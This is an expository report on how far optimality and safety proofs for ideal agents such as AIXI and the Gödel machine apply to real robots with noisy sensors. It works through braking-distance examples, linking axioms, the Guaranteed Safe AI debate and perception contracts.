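# Proofs about ideal agents and robots that learn from noisy observations: which guarantees carry over

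## Ideal agents, robots and what a guarantee says

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an ideal agent is a purely mathematical agent defined to always take the action with the highest expected value under its beliefs, however much computation that takes. Theorists like such agents because they can prove things about them. Some theorems concern how well an ideal agent acts in an unfamiliar environment. Others concern agents that let their operators switch them off, or that improve themselves safely. An example of safe self-improvement is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

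Unlike an ideal agent, a robot has sensors that err, a processor that takes time, a body that can break, and no full description of the place it works in. The theorems may still be useful for robots, because a proof applies to anything that satisfies its premises, and a robot may satisfy some premises exactly and miss others by an amount that an engineer can measure. It is therefore worth checking, for each theorem, how much of the guarantee still holds for a robot.

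In this report, a guarantee is a proved statement that an agent meets some standard in every environment of a stated class. A guarantee carries over to a robot if it holds for the robot unchanged, with a loss we can compute, or under a condition we can check.

### The loop of action, observation and reward

Nearly all of this theory models an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. Rewards may be scarce. In chess, for example, the reward could be +1 or −1 at the end of the game and 0 at every other moment.

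*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) sets out most of the standard notation. On turn t the agent takes action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which is the pair of observation oₜ and reward rₜ. The history h is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. A policy π specifies the agent's next action, or the probability of each possible action, for every history. An environment μ gives the probability μ(e | h, a) of percept e after history h and action a.

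The value of a policy in an environment is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect there. Most theorems discount later rewards, so that the sum stays finite:

V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. V*(μ) is the highest value any policy could reach in μ.

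If the agent knew μ, finding the best policy would be a matter of calculation. It does not know μ. The theory therefore equips it with an environment class M, the set of environments it considers possible, and a prior, which gives each environment ν in M a positive weight w(ν) before the agent has observed anything. The agent's prediction of the next percept is the weighted average of what all its candidate environments predict. The usual symbol for this mixture is ξ:

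ξ(e | h, a) = sum over all ν in M of w(ν) · ν(e | h, a)

After each percept, the agent applies Bayes' rule, multiplying w(ν) by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a). An environment's weight doubles if it gave the percept twice the probability that the mixture did, and falls to zero permanently if it gave the percept zero probability.

All of this depends on the true environment being one of those in M, an assumption called realizability, or a "grain of truth" in game theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this assumption, Bayesian predictions converge to the truth even in a world whose future does not resemble its past. If the true environment is not in M, Bayes' rule still adjusts the weights, but only among environments that are all wrong.

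### Hidden states

A robot's observations rarely reveal the full state of its environment. This is called partial observability, and the standard model for it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. According to *Generalized Object Search* (2023), the model goes back to work by Åström in 1965 and Sondik in 1971 on control systems with incomplete state information, and Kaelbling and colleagues later introduced it to robotics. The classic reference is still *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), by Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra.

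Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the definition in the form that roboticists use. A POMDP consists of

- a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of possible observations Ω;
- a transition model T, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- an observation model O, the probability P(o′ | s′, a) of observing o′ on arriving in s′;
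- a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ and a starting belief b₀, which gives the probability of each state at the outset.

A task that ends after a fixed number of steps also needs that number, the horizon.

The observation model is where sensors come in. Errors in measurement and perception can produce the same observation in several different states, and the robot then cannot tell these states apart, as *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) puts it. A range sensor might show 1.2 m with the wall at 1.1 m, and show 1.2 m again with the wall at 1.3 m. So the agent works with a belief b, a probability for every state, and revises it after each step:

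b′(s′) = P(o′ | s′, a) · [sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)] / η

The sum combines the old belief with the transition model to give the probability that the robot is in each state after the action. The factor in front then gives more weight to the states in which the new observation was likely. Dividing by η makes the probabilities add up to one. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for predicting what comes next, and unlike the history it does not grow.

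A small textbook problem, which Lauri and colleagues use as their running example, shows the benefit of this. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which reduces its total reward by 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door at once gives −45 on average. After one listen the agent can be 85% sure, but opening the better door still gives −6.5 on average. After two listens that agree, Bayes' rule gives 97%, and the average reward for opening that door rises to about +6.7, well above the 2 lost by listening. An optimal POMDP policy gathers information exactly when the expected improvement in later rewards is greater than the reward lost by gathering it. A robot makes the same trade-off when it slows down to get another reading.

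The state in a POMDP may include parts of the robot itself, such as the angles of its joints, so the model can represent uncertainty about the robot's own body. The planner needs T, O and R before it starts. In Lauri and colleagues' account, a domain expert writes these models down or engineers learn them from data. A policy that is optimal for the POMDP is optimal for the world as those models describe it, but the proof of optimality doesn't show that the description is right.

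### AIXI, the widest case

Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, handles the case where nobody can write the models down by including in its class M every environment that a computer program could simulate. In its simplest version, with a fixed last turn m and no discounting, AIXI chooses its action on turn k by Hutter's one-line formula. The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over.

```
aₖ := arg max{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ)
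      × Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))
```

The formula is easiest to read from the end. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program q is a candidate environment that takes the actions a₁ to aₘ and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the percepts in question, among them every percept the agent has already received. AIXI learns because programs that get the history wrong drop out of this sum.

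The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the prior, where ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. It gives simple environments, which have shorter programs, more weight than complicated ones. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

The total reward from the present turn to the last, rₖ + … + rₘ, comes before this. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning. Each sum averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action in response. They alternate because the agent will see each percept before it chooses the next action. The arg max returns the action aₖ for which the whole expression is largest.

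The formula allows for noisy worlds. Hutter points out that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones, so the class already includes them. However, the formula cannot be run, because AIXI is incomputable. AIXI is also not unique. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that several actions may tie for the maximum, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the weights depend on the choice of U.

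In what sense is AIXI optimal, then? It is Bayes-optimal, which means that it maximises the average

sum over all ν in M of w(ν) · V(π, ν).

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the same prior, although AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. This is true more or less by construction, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that expected reward.

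A Bayes-optimal agent gets the best average result over the environments it considers possible, but it can still do badly in the one it is actually in. Suppose that an agent gives a dry floor weight 0.99 and an oily floor weight 0.01. Driving fast earns 10 on the dry floor and −50 on the oily one, while driving slowly earns 5 on either. Driving fast earns 9.4 on average, so the Bayes-optimal agent drives fast. If the floor is oily, the robot crashes into the wall, even though the theorem still holds.

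Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO. Cameras and microphones supply the observations, the actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors of the limbs, and the reward combines battery level, the condition of the body parts and marks from a teacher. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of our world. Hutter writes that without a teacher to guide it at first, it "would simply run out of battery", so he does not expect his optimality theorem to ensure that the robot keeps running.

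Genewein and colleagues note that the choice of U may matter in practice, even though its effect shrinks as data accumulate. The effect shrinks because any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed amount of extra program code. But a robot has a finite life, and a fixed number of bits can correspond to a very large number of collisions. They also report the objection that average performance over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for a machine that has to work in ours. A narrower class M would address this objection, but it requires strong assumptions about the world.

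### The form of a guarantee

Most of the theorems that people would like to apply to robots have a stronger form than Bayes-optimality:

For every environment μ in M, the policy π meets the bound B.

One example is weak asymptotic optimality. Aslanides and colleagues say a policy has this property if, for every μ in M, the gap between the best achievable value and the policy's own value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero with probability one. The definition sets no limit on how long this takes. AIXI does not in general satisfy it, although other Bayesian agents with added exploration do. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) credits Hutter with another guarantee, which depends heavily on the choice of M. A Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best achievable average value in every μ in M, provided that some single policy can do so for all of M.

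Could one extract a promise about each single environment from Bayes-optimality? In a sense, yes. Call the shortfall of π in μ the difference V*(μ) − V(π, μ), which is never negative. Let D be the average shortfall of the Bayes-optimal policy under the prior. The true environment contributes w(μ) times its own shortfall to that average, and the other contributions cannot be negative, so

shortfall of π in μ ≤ D / w(μ).

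On the two floors, D is 0.01 × 55 = 0.55, and the bound for the oily floor is 0.55 / 0.01 = 55. The fast robot loses exactly that much there, so the bound is informative with two environments. Under AIXI's prior, however, an environment that takes a 100-bit program to describe may have a weight of about 2^(−100), and the bound is then the average shortfall multiplied by roughly 10^30. A warehouse would take far more than 100 bits to describe, which would make the multiplier even larger. Rewards have a ceiling, so a bound of that size excludes nothing.

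To apply a guarantee of the form "for every μ in M" to a robot, one must show that the robot's surroundings belong to M and that the robot really executes π. If both are true, B follows. Usually at least one is false or in doubt, and then four verdicts are possible.

The guarantee may hold unchanged. For example, a theorem that holds for all speeds up to 2 m/s applies without further argument to a robot that never exceeds 1.5 m/s.

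A guarantee may hold with a computable loss when the robot departs from the theorem's premises and a second theorem gives a weaker bound based on the size of the departure. Lauri and colleagues give the example of an unending POMDP, which requires planning infinitely far ahead, something no planner can do. If a planner looks t steps ahead, and the step from t − 1 to t changed its value estimates by at most ε, then those estimates are within γε/(1 − γ) of the true optimal values for the unending task, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.19. Whether that is tolerable depends on the task.

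A guarantee may hold only under a checkable condition, meaning one that somebody can test on the actual machine before or while it runs. An example is that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² on this floor. The condition that the true environment is in a class M often can't be checked this way, because if M is very wide, there may be no test that could show the condition to be false.

If the guarantee fails, the theorem gives no assurance about the robot. The robot may still work well, but the evidence for that has to come from somewhere else.

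### A robot that has to stop

Take a wheeled robot that drives at v = 2 m/s towards an obstacle. Its brakes slow it by b = 2 m/s², and a range sensor measures the distance ahead 10 times a second. Braking from 2 m/s takes v/b = 1 second. The speed falls evenly from 2 m/s to zero, so the robot averages 1 m/s while it brakes and covers

v²/2b = 4/4 = 1.0 m.

In the ideal proof, the policy is to brake fully as soon as the obstacle is 1.0 m away. The robot needs 1.0 m to stop, so it always avoids the obstacle. (Strictly, it must start braking slightly more than 1.0 m away, or its bumper will touch the obstacle when it stops.) In the general form, M contains every position of a stationary obstacle more than 1.0 m ahead of the robot at the start, π is the braking rule, and B is the requirement that the robot never drives into the obstacle.

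Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to verify controllers for real kinds of wheeled robot, and their proof for stationary obstacles centres on the same v²/2b as this simple example. They show that the distance to the obstacle exceeds v²/2b each time round the control loop, whatever the controller chooses. Their rule for when the robot may accelerate is longer than the two-line version because it adds distance for delay and for the speed the robot gains during it. They write that formal verification can establish that a model contains no bugs, but it "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

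The two-line proof has a model too, though it never states it. At least four assumptions are at work.

- *Exact readings.* The proof treats "the sensor shows 1.0 m" and "the obstacle is 1.0 m away" as the same fact. On a robot they are two facts, with a sensor in between.
- *Instant reaction.* Braking begins at the very moment when the distance reaches 1.0 m. But the sensor delivers a reading only every tenth of a second, and the robot covers 0.2 m between one reading and the next, before the processor has done anything with the number. Mitsch and colleagues remark that without some upper limit on the delay their robot would not be safe at all, because its controller might never run.
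- *Known brakes.* The figure of 2 m/s² has to be right for these tyres, this load and this floor. It stands in the denominator, so an error in it goes straight into the distance: brakes that manage only 1 m/s² need 2.0 m.
- *A correctly recognised obstacle.* The proof starts at the point where there is an obstacle at a known distance. If the sensor's beam passes through a glass door, the robot never reaches that point, and the arithmetic about braking has nothing to work on.

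These assumptions fail in different ways. If someone can put a limit on the errors in the readings and the delays in the reaction, it may be possible to compute how much they weaken the guarantee. The brakes can be measured, which suggests a condition that someone could check. The glass door is a worse problem than either, because extra stopping distance does not help when the robot fails to detect the obstacle.

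### The order of the checks

Testing a theorem's assumptions in the order they arise in the loop saves work. Observations come first, so the first test is whether anything the robot receives corresponds to the theorem's input. A range sensor delivers a voltage or a list of numbers, while the input to the braking proof is "an obstacle, 1.0 m ahead". If nothing connects the two, the guarantee does not carry over, even with a faster processor, and the remaining assumptions need not be tested.

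If there is a connection, the next check is how far the distance reported by the sensors can differ from the real one. Then comes computation, since the robot has to turn the reading into an action before the reading is out of date. The ideal agent doesn't have this problem because its calculations take no time. Learning comes next because it happens over many turns of the loop. A robot that doesn't yet know how its brakes behave on a wet floor has to find out by braking on one, and the guarantee has to hold while it learns.

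A robot's body calls into question the model in which agent and world are separate and take turns. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. AIXI's policy stays fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite it. The wheeled robot's controller, however, is a circuit board bolted to the chassis a few centimetres behind the bumper, where a collision could damage it.

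## Check whether the robot's observations can enter the proof

Most theorems about ideal agents don't cover how a sensor's output becomes a statement about the world. The Gödel machine is an exception, because its design specifies how an observation becomes a line in a proof. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes the design in enough detail to trace a reading from the register to the conclusion.

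### How the Gödel machine works

The machine is a computer with a single life of cycles numbered from 1 to T. Its memory at cycle t is a string of bits, s(t), which includes inputs from the environment (x), outputs such as control signals for a robot's motors (y), and the software (p). At the start, p contains a program for acting in the environment, which could be any standard learning algorithm, even a poor one. It also contains a proof searcher, which looks for proofs that some change to p would be an improvement.

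A change is an improvement if it raises utility. In the standard case, utility is the reward that the machine can expect from the present cycle to the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T), given s and Env

Env is the state of the environment. The expectation depends on a probability distribution μ, which describes how the environment reacts. The machine may not know μ, but it assumes that μ belongs to an environment class M.

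Schmidhuber's example is a robot that burns at least a litre of gasoline an hour and has to find hidden depots, each with a limited supply. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime. It dies when its tank is empty, when it falls off a cliff, or after 100 years, whichever comes first.

To prove anything about such a robot, the proof searcher needs axioms, which are statements it may use without proving them. They come in six groups.

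- *Hardware axioms* describe how each instruction changes the memory. One example concerns the instruction pointer, the register with the address of the next instruction. It goes up by one every cycle unless it would overflow or a certain bit signals a jump.
- *Reward axioms* fix what each event is worth and what each action costs. In one example the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read 11. For a robot, bumping into an obstacle can count as a punishment.
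- *Environment axioms* restrict how the environment may produce new inputs in response to the machine's outputs. They define M. They can be as loose as "some computable distribution" or strict enough to predict every input.
- *Uncertainty axioms* are the usual axioms of probability theory, together with arithmetic and rules for handling strings of bits.
- *Initial state axioms* record what the memory contained at cycle 1, including the software.
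- *Utility axioms* define u.

Under the gasoline robot's environment axioms, the world's reactions come from the Speed Prior, a distribution that gives little weight to environments that are hard to compute.

The proof searcher runs small programs that generate proofs. These programs can also write a candidate piece of new software, which Schmidhuber calls switchprog. The search ends when it produces a proof of the target theorem:

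u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs switchprog, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. Otherwise, the machine keeps running its current software. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking a proof takes time. Once the searcher has its proof, a fixed routine checks that t₁ has not passed and then sets the bit to 1.

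Suppose the gasoline robot's first program explores at random, and a switchprog would send the robot straight back to a depot it passed an hour ago. The robot makes this change only if it can prove that the change would increase its expected remaining lifetime.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem shows that, for any formally specified utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different one. So the machine won't accept a small improvement and miss a much larger one that it would have found a minute later, even though the target theorem compares only one candidate with the existing software.

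The proof is short. If the switchbit stays at 0, the present software keeps running, including its search. The utility on the right-hand side of the target theorem therefore accounts for every better switchprog the search would find later and the time needed to find it. If waiting were better, the left-hand side would not be greater, and the machine could not have proved that it was.

That last step, concluding that the rewrite really is better, requires the axioms to be true as well as consistent. For example, axioms stating that there is a full depot behind the next hill may be consistent even if nothing is there, and a robot can validly derive from them that it should drive there. Consistency guarantees only that the machine cannot also prove the opposite. Schmidhuber's heading for the theorem does include the qualification "Given u and A", where A is the system of axioms.

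The theorem also does not cover what happens before the first rewrite. If a robot's initial program drives it off a cliff before it finds a target theorem, the theorem still holds, because the robot never made a bad change to itself. Schmidhuber also concedes in *Gödel Machines* that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove. Later designs avoid this restriction by testing changes instead of proving that they help.

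### How a reading becomes a theorem

Six instructions can affect the proof under construction, and none of them can insert a false step. They fetch an axiom, apply a rule of inference, delete a theorem to save space, write a switchprog, check for a target theorem, and read the memory (state2theorem).

The instruction state2theorem takes two numbers, m and n, reads bits m to n, and adds to the proof a theorem that those bits had those values at that time. In Schmidhuber's example, a program calls it on bits 6 to 9 at cycle 7,770,000, and it returns the theorem that these bits were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555. It uses the 5,555 cycles in between for preliminary checks and for reading the clock, which keeps changing. If part of memory would change while the instruction was reading it, the instruction does nothing.

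The machine can get a theorem by looking because the theorem is about the machine's own memory, which it has just inspected. Schmidhuber calls the instruction a "non-traditional online interface between syntax and semantics", meaning between the symbols in a proof and the things they stand for.

Suppose the gasoline robot's fuel gauge writes tenths of a litre into five input bits, and at t₁ these bits hold 01011, which is binary for 11, or 1.1 litres. The machine can then use "the fuel bits held 01011 at t₁" as a theorem and combine it with the environment axioms to derive predictions. Schmidhuber's example of such a prediction is entirely about the contents of registers. If one group of bits holds 01011 and another holds 00000, then under every μ in M there is a moment in the next 15,597 cycles at which six input bits will read 011011 with a probability above 0.998.

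Even a statement about registers is not quite certain on a physical machine, because a memory cell can fail. Schmidhuber accepts that all physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should attach a probability to each theorem. For most robots this correction is small, because memory errors are far rarer than sensor errors.

### The axiom that links the register to the world

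Now give the braking robot the same equipment. Its range sensor writes the distance ahead, in tenths of a metre, into five bits, and the bits are 01100, or 12. The instruction state2theorem delivers

"the range register held 01100 at t₁",

while the braking proof needs

"an obstacle stood 1.2 m ahead at t₁".

To infer an obstacle's distance from the range register, the machine needs a further axiom, such as "at every time t, if the register holds n, the nearest obstacle is n/10 metres ahead."

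The hardware axioms cannot establish that a reading of n means a distance of n/10 metres. They describe how the memory changes from cycle to cycle, but Schmidhuber explicitly excludes inputs from the environment. An engineer can add this as an axiom to the environment group, but could just as easily add one with n/5. Either is consistent with everything else the machine has, and the proof searcher could reason validly from either, so someone has to measure the distance with a tape to find out which is right. If a technician later replaces the sensor with a model that reports twentieths of a metre, 01100 will mean 0.6 m instead of 1.2 m. The proofs in memory will still be valid, but a robot travelling at 2 m/s needs 1.0 m to stop, so it will not have enough room.

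A false axiom of this kind can cause a worse problem than a wrong distance. Suppose the axioms rule out any rise in the range reading while the robot drives forward, and a person standing in front of the robot walks away. The reading rises, state2theorem records it, and the machine's theorems now contradict each other. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove the target theorem for any switchprog. Schmidhuber points out that probabilistic axioms avoid this problem, because an observation cannot contradict a prediction that gave it a small probability. A linking axiom for a real sensor should therefore allow for error, even if the sensor is very good.

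The machine's proof could leave out obstacles and metres, because its utility depends on rewards, which reach it as bits. An environment axiom could state that if the range register is below 01010 while the motors are at full speed, the collision bit will probably switch on within a second. The machine could then prove that braking raises its expected reward. But the robot's owner wants to avoid collisions, and will only be satisfied with this theorem if the collision bit switches on whenever the robot hits something. The link between register and world is therefore still necessary, but at the end of the proof instead of the beginning.

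### Pape and Kok's objection

Leo Pape and Arthur Kok thought the difficulty was more fundamental than a missing axiom. Their paper *Real-World Limits to Algorithmic Intelligence* (2011) criticises theories, including Hutter's and Schmidhuber's, that draw conclusions about humans and robots from theorems about computation. They agree that a proof can be a solid reason to expect a machine to function properly, but they reject the assumption that one can specify the world completely in formal terms.

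Pape and Kok begin by arguing that an observer distinguishes objects by applying rules, rather than finding them ready-made. For example, it might group regions of similar colour in an image, then relate those regions by further rules to identify a moving object. People treat a glass and the table under it as two objects because, if they treated them as one, the rules for what happens when somebody pushes the table part would be complicated. On this view, what an observer knows about an object therefore depends on the rules it used, and the observer has no direct knowledge of what caused its sensations. Pape and Kok take this from Kant, who called that unknown cause the thing-in-itself.

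Pape and Kok then argue that to specify an object completely, one must specify its parts, and their parts, down to elementary objects that have none. Suppose that these are bits. If bits have properties that distinguish them from one another, describing those properties requires concepts more basic than bits, so bits are not elementary. If bits have no properties, nothing distinguishes them, and no computer could compute with them. Pape and Kok say that the same is true of the smallest particles in physics. They conclude that the assumption of a fully formalised world contradicts itself, and that no proof about an algorithmic agent that interacts with the world can rest on it.

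The dilemma about bits is not very convincing. Mathematicians are used to objects without parts, such as the points of a plane, which they distinguish by relations such as distance. Bits on a tape differ in position and value, and it is hard to see why having a value should mean that a bit has parts. The claim about rules is much stronger, at least for robots, where it is almost literally true. The braking robot's software applies a rule such as "a strong echo is an obstacle", and by that rule a glass door is not an object.

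The Gödel machine's theorem does not seem to need a fully formalised world. Its environment axioms state only that the process μ that generates the robot's inputs is one of the distributions in a set M, which can be as large as one likes. Schmidhuber considers even environments that no computer could simulate, and replies that physicists reason about uncountably many real numbers using finite strings of symbols. The theorem has the form "if μ is in M, then the rewrite is an improvement", which can be true whatever the world consists of.

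This reply answers Pape and Kok's conclusion as they state it, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the theorem. The user still has to show that μ is in M, and no proof inside the machine can show that. Pape and Kok give a good reason not to expect such a proof. The elements of M are distributions over inputs, somebody's rules for turning the world into bits produce those inputs, and the axioms apply only after that conversion.

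### Proofs that depend on a prior

To compare expected utilities across a class of environments M, the machine usually needs a prior as well as the class itself, and the choice of prior can determine what the machine is able to prove.

Suppose the gasoline robot has enough fuel to reach only one depot. The near depot holds 20 hours of fuel in environment ν₁ and none in ν₂. The far depot holds 5 hours of fuel in both. If the prior gives ν₁ a weight of 0.5, driving to the near depot yields 10 further hours on average, and the robot can prove that it should rewrite itself to go there. If the prior gives ν₁ a weight of 0.2, the average falls to 4 hours, and the robot can prove that it should go to the far depot. M is the same in both cases and neither proof contains an error. The conclusions differ because the priors differ, and a robot that drives to the near depot may find no fuel there.

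Schmidhuber allows utility functions that measure worst-case performance, which avoids the need for weights. By that standard, the far depot is better whatever the prior, because its worst case is 5 hours and the alternative's is none. The proof still depends on M, so if the far depot is also dry in some third environment that nobody put into M, the proof does not cover that environment.

If assumptions of this sort are unavoidable, one can aim for something less than proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) discusses how difficult it is to prove ethical properties of AI systems and proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure. This is a sensible aim for a robot, but the estimate also depends on a prior. A failure probability of one in a million calculated from ν₁ and ν₂ is correct only if those are the environments that matter.

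### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

In the 2020s the same disagreement came up again, now about policy. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that society should rely on provably safe AI systems. David Dalrymple and colleagues then proposed a general scheme called "Guaranteed Safe AI". Its three components are a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The scheme closely resembles the Gödel machine, with the world model in place of the environment axioms, the specification in place of the utility axioms, and the verifier in place of the proof searcher.

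Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing software, and likes formal verification. But in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because its defenders still have to show that the world model matches the real world accurately enough. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify formally that their products are safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

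Someone who sides with Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that the proof should start from physics, since physicists have well-tested laws for matter at everyday energies and engineers have precise models of fluids, circuits and elastic materials. For a laser range sensor, this works up to a point. Light travels at a known speed, so a pulse that returns after 8 nanoseconds has covered 2.4 m, and whatever reflected it is 1.2 m away. We can therefore replace the crude linking axiom with a better one, but the better axiom holds only if the lens is clean, the timer is accurate, and the nearest obstacle reflects enough light. The laws of optics explain why a pulse passes through a glass door, but we can't derive from them that there is a glass door in the corridor.

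A more promising approach is for designers to choose systems, and sometimes surroundings, that are easy to verify. The owner of a warehouse can put a reflective strip across every glass door at the height of the sensor. An inspector can then walk round the building and check that the nearest obstacle reflects enough light. This option is much less available for a delivery robot on a public pavement, and hardly available at all for a machine whose products have to be safe inside a human body.

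Two recent results bear on whether such proofs are possible at all, and the first is the more serious problem for an engineer with one robot. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" is bound to be incomplete. "Obstacle" is also an external concept with ambiguous cases, such as a plastic bag, a puddle or a low kerb. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concludes that no finite formal verifier can certify every case of policy-compliant behaviour if the cases can be arbitrarily complex, and that more computing power would not help. But a five-bit range register has only 32 possible values, and a verifier that fails on some very complex case may still handle all of them.

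As a remedy, Young proposes looking for safety bounds that hardware enforces physically, whatever the software does. One example would be a gearbox that cannot turn the wheels faster than 1.5 m/s. The claim that the robot never exceeds 1.5 m/s on level ground does not depend on a sensor or a definition of an obstacle. It is also a weaker guarantee, since a robot can do harm at 1.5 m/s.

The scheme has received public money. Dalrymple is a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body whose Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. The two Oxford projects cover AI in business processes and the coordination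 of heat pumps, batteries and electric vehicles on the power grid. Much of the input in both consists of records and meter readings, which take fewer steps to turn into symbols for a proof than a robot's camera images do.

By January 2026 Dalrymple, who is in charge of the programme, was warning that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time. He advised technical work to control and mitigate the harm, according to Storyboard18's report of his interview with The Guardian, *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026). He was talking about timing and did not say that the scheme was unsound, but his warning suggests that nobody should plan a robot's safety around a complete guarantee arriving soon.

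Robotics engineers already use specifications and verifiers on a smaller scale, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several examples. Lang2LTL translates navigation commands into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, or eventually, be true. RoboGuard uses a trusted language model to turn safety rules into the same kind of formula, then builds a controller that reconciles them with a plan that may be malicious. The paper concludes that the guarantees are precise but hold only relative to the specification and a model of the system, and that writing the specification can itself introduce errors. It cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether their meaning was accurate remained an open question.

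In temporal logic, the braking robot's rule would be "always, if *obstacle-near*, then *brake*". The verifier can prove that a controller obeys this rule, but the proof treats *obstacle-near* as a symbol that is either true or false at each step. Some other program has to determine which, and the proof doesn't cover that program.

### Why "pedestrian" has no specification over pixels

For a robot with a camera, that other program is usually a neural network. To verify the network as well, we would have to prove that it reports a pedestrian exactly when the image contains one. That proof would need a formal specification of which images contain pedestrians, and nobody knows how to write one.

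Part of the trouble is that there are too many possible images to list. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with about 24,000 digits. A rule would have to cover people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas, in carnival costumes and half hidden behind vans, and exclude statues and coats on hooks. People can tell the difference but cannot say how. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates this in a passage on turning what a system has learned into verified code, with the example of a physicist who could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm she had discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother.

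No rule over pixels could be entirely right, also because an image does not always determine whether a pedestrian is present. A life-size photograph of a man on the side of a bus can produce the same image as a man standing in front of the bus. Even a complete specification over pixels would give the same answer in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

### Contracts on perception error

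Engineers can avoid this problem by leaving the pixels out of the proof. They write a perception contract, which specifies how far the perception module's output may be from the truth rather than what the module should do with each image. They assume the contract in the proof about the controller and test separately whether the module satisfies it.

Let a camera and a neural network replace the range sensor on the braking robot and write to the same five bits. If the network finds nothing, it writes 11111, the maximum, which means that the path is clear for at least 3.1 m. A suitable contract would be:

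In daylight on this building's floors, the nearest person or other obstacle in the robot's path is never more than 0.1 m closer than the register indicates.

The proof then needs only numbers. Ignoring delays, a robot that brakes fully as soon as the register shows 1.1 m has at least 1.0 m left, which is the distance it needs to stop. The contract uses the words "person" and "obstacle", but nobody has to define them in terms of pixels. The engineers test the module by putting people and boxes in front of the robot and measuring the distances, and they can recognise a person without a formal definition.

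The contract deliberately limits only overestimates of distance. If the module reports an obstacle at 1.1 m when the real one is at 2 m, the robot stops early, which is a nuisance but not a danger. A missed obstacle counts as a very large overestimate. If the robot is 1 m from a glass door and the register shows 3.1 m, the error exceeds the contract's limit by 2 m. The argument now covers the glass door, which the original proof did not, and a tester who thinks of glass doors can check for this error. However, a module that always reports an obstacle at 0 m also satisfies the contract, and the robot never moves, so the designers need a second requirement that limits false alarms.

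High accuracy cannot replace a contract. A module whose average error is 2 cm may still be wrong by a metre in one image out of a thousand, and the robot may have to brake on that image. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) makes the same point about world models, the learned models that a system uses to predict the results of its actions. Predictive accuracy alone does not make them safe, because errors in observations can lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, argues for world models that a verifier can analyse, which could give them something like a contract. It cites work in which the error introduced by simplifying the world can be measured.

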